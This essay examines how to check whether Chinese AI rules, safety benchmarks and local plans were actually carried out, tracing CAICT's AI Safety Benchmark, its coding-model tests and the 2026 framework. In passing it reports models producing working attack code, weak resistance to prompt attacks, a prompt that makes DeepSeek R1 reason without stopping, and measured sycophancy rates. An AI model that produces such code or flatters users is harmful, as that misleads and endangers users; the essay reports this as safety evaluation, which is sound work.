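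Other parts of the government also had reasons to want changes. CAC drafted the companion measures, then issued them jointly with MIIT, the NDRC, the police ministry and the market regulator. The State Council's "AI+" plan had already called for faster development of companion AI, as a CAICT official noted in a commentary published with the draft. A rule that deprived the industry of its training data would have fit poorly with that plan, even if no company had complained.

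CAC may also have had its own doubts. Six weeks before the final text appeared, Singer and Sheehan called the consent rule a "prime candidate" for softening. They reasoned that CAC officials presumably knew how much it would hurt China's competitiveness, and that regulators had spent three years making compliance easier out of the same concern. Ding based his own prediction about core socialist values on the difficulty of enforcement. If regulators had softened that rule because they could not enforce it, this would not have been evidence of company resistance either.

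Looking at what companies asked for and did not get can help separate these explanations. Alibaba asked for looser control of training data, but the draft national standard came out a month later with the 5% limit intact, and the final text kept it. The registered-model rule best supports Ding, because the industry objected and TC260 dropped the rule, although experts had objected as well. Across all three sets of rules, regulators gave way mostly on duties that made models expensive or impossible to build, but held firm on political content. This pattern fits company pressure, but it equally fits a government that wants a strong AI industry under political control.

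"Resistance" is also an odd word for how the security standard came about. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and SenseTime helped draft the February 2024 document, alongside CESI, universities and a research institute of the police ministry. DeepSeek joined the list of drafters for the final version. These companies helped write the text they would have to follow, so they could raise objections before the public saw a draft. Ding is right that Chinese companies act on their own interests, but comparing the drafts does not show that they forced the government to retreat.

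Softer wording may not mean more lenient enforcement, either. A duty to take "effective measures" lets officials decide what is effective, and they can demand more than the text requires. Bit Wise cites the technology company NetEase as saying that provincial offices of CAC often expect higher scores than the standard sets. The standard calls for a bank of 2,000 test questions, but NetEase recommends 5,000 to 10,000. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a commercial reason to make compliance sound demanding. On the other hand, Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing training data are hard to enforce, and a Beijing technology worker argued that companies can hide data that violate these rules.

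The companion measures had visible effects despite the concession on consent. According to the rights group Human Rights in China (HRIC), Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao suspended their custom companion features when the rules took effect in July 2026. Some users mourned the loss of bots they described as "like my lover".

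## Checking what was carried out

Regulators can publish a rule without enforcing it, and an institute can announce a series of tests and stop after the first. Ding has gone back to several Chinese announcements months or years later to see what came of them. In the longest of these checks, he made a mistake and later corrected it in the newsletter.

The first step is to record what the issuer promised in enough detail to check it later. In July 2026, for example, a research centre under MIIT announced a new AI safety benchmark, meaning a standard set of tests for comparing models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to help build it and planned to cover 31 risks. Someone checking in 2027 would look for a finished set of tests, then look for results, and then count how many of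 the 31 risks the results covered.

The next step is to check the issuer's own channels after some months, because the press covers launches more than routine updates. The references in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* show that CAICT announced the early rounds of its benchmark on WeChat, and an English-language search could easily miss those announcements. Developers of software tests often keep a page on GitHub, which shows the date of the last change.

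A reader who finds no evidence that a plan was carried out has to consider whether the evidence exists but was missed. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* is careful about this when it discusses the "Deep Alignment" project, which the industry alliance that CAICT manages announced in October 2023. The project was to produce a guide to aligning AI with human values. A year later, the survey's researchers wrote only that they "could not yet find outputs" from it.

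According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, but only nine had results published by launch. The count is good evidence about disclosure, but it is a poor measure of testing because the companies may have tested other models without publishing the results.

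### The first results of the AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT released the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark on 10 April 2024, and *ChinAI #261* (Ding, 2024) covered them five days later. The benchmark, which CAICT built with the industry alliance, contained 400,000 questions in Chinese, covering text, images and video.

In the first round, CAICT put 7,343 questions to eight language models. Seven were Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and SenseTime's Sensechat, and the eighth was Meta's Llama 2. The questions covered 12 categories, including pornography, dangerous chemicals, religious bias, corporate confidentiality and "anti-human tendencies".

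Each model received two scores. The Responsibility Score is the share of questions that the model answered accurately and appropriately. The Safety Score also counts refusals as correct. A model that refused every question would get 100% for safety and zero for responsibility, so the two scores have to be read together. CAICT named the eight models but did not say which model got which scores.

### Three benchmarks in mid-2025

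In issue #315 of ChinAI, Ding checked on this benchmark and two others that Chinese organizations had launched at about the same time.

| Benchmark | Developers | Launched | What Ding found in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCLUE-Safety | SuperCLUE, a benchmarking group | September 2023 | Last update in January 2024 |
| Flames | Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University | November 2023 | Last update in December 2023; leaderboard still showed the results from then |
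| AI Safety Benchmark | CAICT and the industry alliance | April 2024 | New results every quarter, most recently on 8 May 2025 |

*SC-Safety* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes SuperCLUE-Safety as a set of 4,912 open-ended questions that testers ask over several rounds of conversation. The questions cover what issue #264 of ChinAI lists as traditional safety, responsible AI and "instruction attacks". Flames tests value alignment in Chinese.

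The lack of updates to SuperCLUE-Safety is fairly strong evidence that the group had put its effort elsewhere, because it was updating its other benchmarks at least weekly. But Ding found an article on the Chinese news portal Sohu about how a model from the phone maker OPPO had performed on the safety benchmark in September 2024, and he thought "abandoned" was "probably too harsh". In December 2024, SuperCLUE released a separate security benchmark with a research institute of the police ministry, and some of its questions tested resistance to jailbreaks. Developers can also run Flames or SuperCLUE-Safety on their own models without telling the organizers, or use international benchmarks. Ding's check therefore shows that two organizers had stopped updating their benchmarks, but companies may have continued testing.

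Foreign governments have a practical interest in such checks. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* named CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab among the five most promising Chinese partners for foreign AI safety institutes. According to an August 2025 note on the survey's web page, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, China has since unveiled an official counterpart, CnAISDA, a network mostly of institutions in the survey. An institute looking for a testing partner would want to know which of these institutions continue their tests.

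### What Ding missed

Ding called CAICT's benchmark "the clear standout" for regular updates but thought its scope was shrinking. In the last round of 2024, CAICT tested nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and seven language models against several kinds of attack. The May 2025 update covered only hallucination, models' tendency to make things up.

He repeated this conclusion in January 2026, in issue #343 of ChinAI. The CAICT governance report he was translating seemed to confirm it. In the half he had read, the only reference to the benchmark concerned a hallucination test, in which all fifteen models had hallucination rates above 10%.

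In March 2026, Ding wrote in issue #351 of ChinAI that he had "wrongly determined" that the scope had shrunk and had missed CAICT's tests of 15 coding models, which write computer programs. CAICT had released the results in July 2025.

Judging by the dates, the repetition in January was the worse error. Issue #315 mentions nothing from CAICT after 8 May 2025, so the coding results may not have been out when Ding checked. By January they had been public for about six months, and CAICT had published them in full in November. Ding quoted his old conclusion without searching again. A finding that something has not happened can go out of date at any time, so it needs a date and a fresh search before anyone reuses it.

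Ding may also have conceded too much in the correction. AI Safety in China took the coding tests into account and still concluded that CAICT's published results had narrowed in 2025 to hallucination and the security of coding models. The 2024 framework had covered many more subjects, including bias, mental health, privacy and political content.

However, Ding overstated the breadth of the early benchmark. He illustrated it with two topics, which he translated as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists "Inclination for anti-humanity" among the 12 categories in the first round, but "Appeal for power" appears only in the wider framework. Ding was therefore partly comparing what CAICT planned to test in 2024 with what it reported in 2025.

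The translation "Appeal for power" is also doubtful. It suggests a test for AI that seeks control, but the Chinese term (权利诉求) more likely means "appeals for rights", such as a model's request for legal personhood. The Chinese words for "rights" and "power" sound the same and differ by one character. CAICT's graphic contained other typing errors, so *Chinese AISI Counterparts* does not rule out that "power" was the intended word.

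### The coding tests

CAICT published the full coding results on 24 November 2025, together with a 58-page report on AI safety. It had tested 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

AI Safety in China reports that when testers without expert knowledge asked for attack code, they got code that worked in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. It also reports that the models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

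The report helps explain why CAICT put so much work into coding. It ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gives high priority to harms that current systems already cause, and medium-low priority to loss of control over a future general AI, because it rates that risk as very severe but unlikely in the near term. It does not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, although CAICT's president had spoken publicly about their importance.

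The report gives most of its scores without naming the models. CAICT writes, for example, that harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model released in 2025" rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it. A 200% increase means the figure tripled, which could be a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Without the model's name, outsiders can't repeat the test or find out whether the developer fixed the problem.

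The report is more useful where it names a model. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes. Researchers at Peking University found that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason without stopping, and anyone with a copy of R1 can try that prompt.

Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, but it lets them choose what the public learns. CAICT planned to issue certificates after its 2026 assessments, so a company that did well could show its certificate to customers while one that did badly stayed unnamed. Anonymous scores don't raise the 3.6% in SemiAnalysis's count, which includes only results that readers can match to a specific model.

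### The 2026 overhaul

On 10 February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. It added "frontier safety", which includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for particular industries, such as energy and finance, and for AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user. A month later, Ding reported that CAICT was inviting companies to register for assessments in June and July, including tests of coding models and AI smartphones.

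AI Safety in China noted that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new framework. The year's first results were for agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

CAICT's next known results came out on 5 November 2026. TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) reports that CAICT tested 26 models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of facts or principles. The average rate was 9.4% and the highest was 25.5%. Few models were near the average, with fourteen above 10% and eleven below 5%. TMTPost's notice doesn't name any of the models tested.

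These results show that CAICT kept its benchmark going, since it was still publishing more than two and a half years after the first round. They also cover new subjects. But neither round tests for deception or loss of control as the February framework describes them, so that part of the overhaul has still only been announced.

### Hangzhou AI Town

Spending records are another way to check whether a plan was carried out. In a 2020 essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Ding used Hangzhou AI Town to show how local governments carry out national AI strategy, and he quoted the passage in issue #341 of ChinAI. The town is a business cluster meant to link Alibaba, Zhejiang University, graduates returning from abroad and local companies. According to its audit report for 2019, it paid out 43 million RMB (roughly $6 million) that year for research and development, office costs and cloud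 computing.

An audit is better evidence than a budget or a target because it records actual spending. It does not show what the companies achieved with the money, or whether they would have managed without it. One year's figure from one town is also weak evidence of local spending across China.

The payments are even harder to attribute to the State Council's 2017 plan. The town opened on 9 July 2017, eleven days before the plan came out. Local officials may have known about the plan in advance, or the State Council may have adopted an approach that cities such as Hangzhou were already taking. Although the plan did not create the town, the town is a good example of local governments doing what the plan called for.

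Interviews can fill in some of what an audit leaves out. In 2025, founders in the town told the New York Times that they could either take government funding and design their product for the Chinese market, or raise enough money themselves to open an office in a place like Singapore and look for foreign investors. For most, only the first was feasible. This suggests that public money influenced what the companies built, though founders who had moved to a subsidized cluster probably depend on it more than most founders do.

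### The social credit system

The Chinese government wanted its social credit system to combine companies' data with "credit" information on individuals in one comprehensive dataset. In #341, Ding explained that companies would not want to contribute because their data were commercially valuable and government departments had been careless about data security. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over data on customers' loans. The analysts Martin Chorzempa and Samm Sacks concluded that the lack of basic data sharing was one of the system's "most overlooked roadblocks".

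A reported refusal is stronger evidence than a missing update. Companies could still have been using SuperCLUE's safety benchmark after SuperCLUE stopped posting about it. In the case of the loan data, reporters learned that two companies had refused a request. A reader who knew only the government's stated ambition would have thought the database was far more complete than it was.

The refusal covers only one type of data and one scheme. It does not show that the companies withheld data from other authorities, such as the police or the courts, or that they never compromised later. It also does not mean that the whole social credit system failed, since the government could build other parts of it from its own records.

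### Registered generative AI services

Registration is the clearest sign that companies are following a rule. Chinese regulators require providers of many public AI services to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before launch. In #315, Ding recommended Kendra Schaefer's analysis of the 3,739 generative AI tools in China's algorithm registry. Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium, asked readers to imagine having such a list for the United States, and said China's exists because of the country's "rather heavy-handed governance of the online environment".

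The registration of 3,739 tools suggests that companies did not think they could ignore the rule. However, one company can register several tools, and many companies can build tools on the same model. The algorithm registry is also separate from the registration of generative AI models, so the figure is not a count of models that passed a security assessment. Ding had linked to a comparison of the two registration systems in April 2024.

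The registry also cannot show how many services never registered. To estimate that, a researcher would have to sample AI services from Chinese app stores and look each one up in the registry. Schaefer rightly treated the data as a starting point for other research.

Registration is also weak evidence of how safe a service is. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, discussed the rules for the most advanced models in an interview that Ding recommended in #351. The rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to Zhang, they depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government".

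Even when officials assess a service, the result may not stay valid for long. If a company changes its model every few months, people may no longer be using the version that officials assessed.
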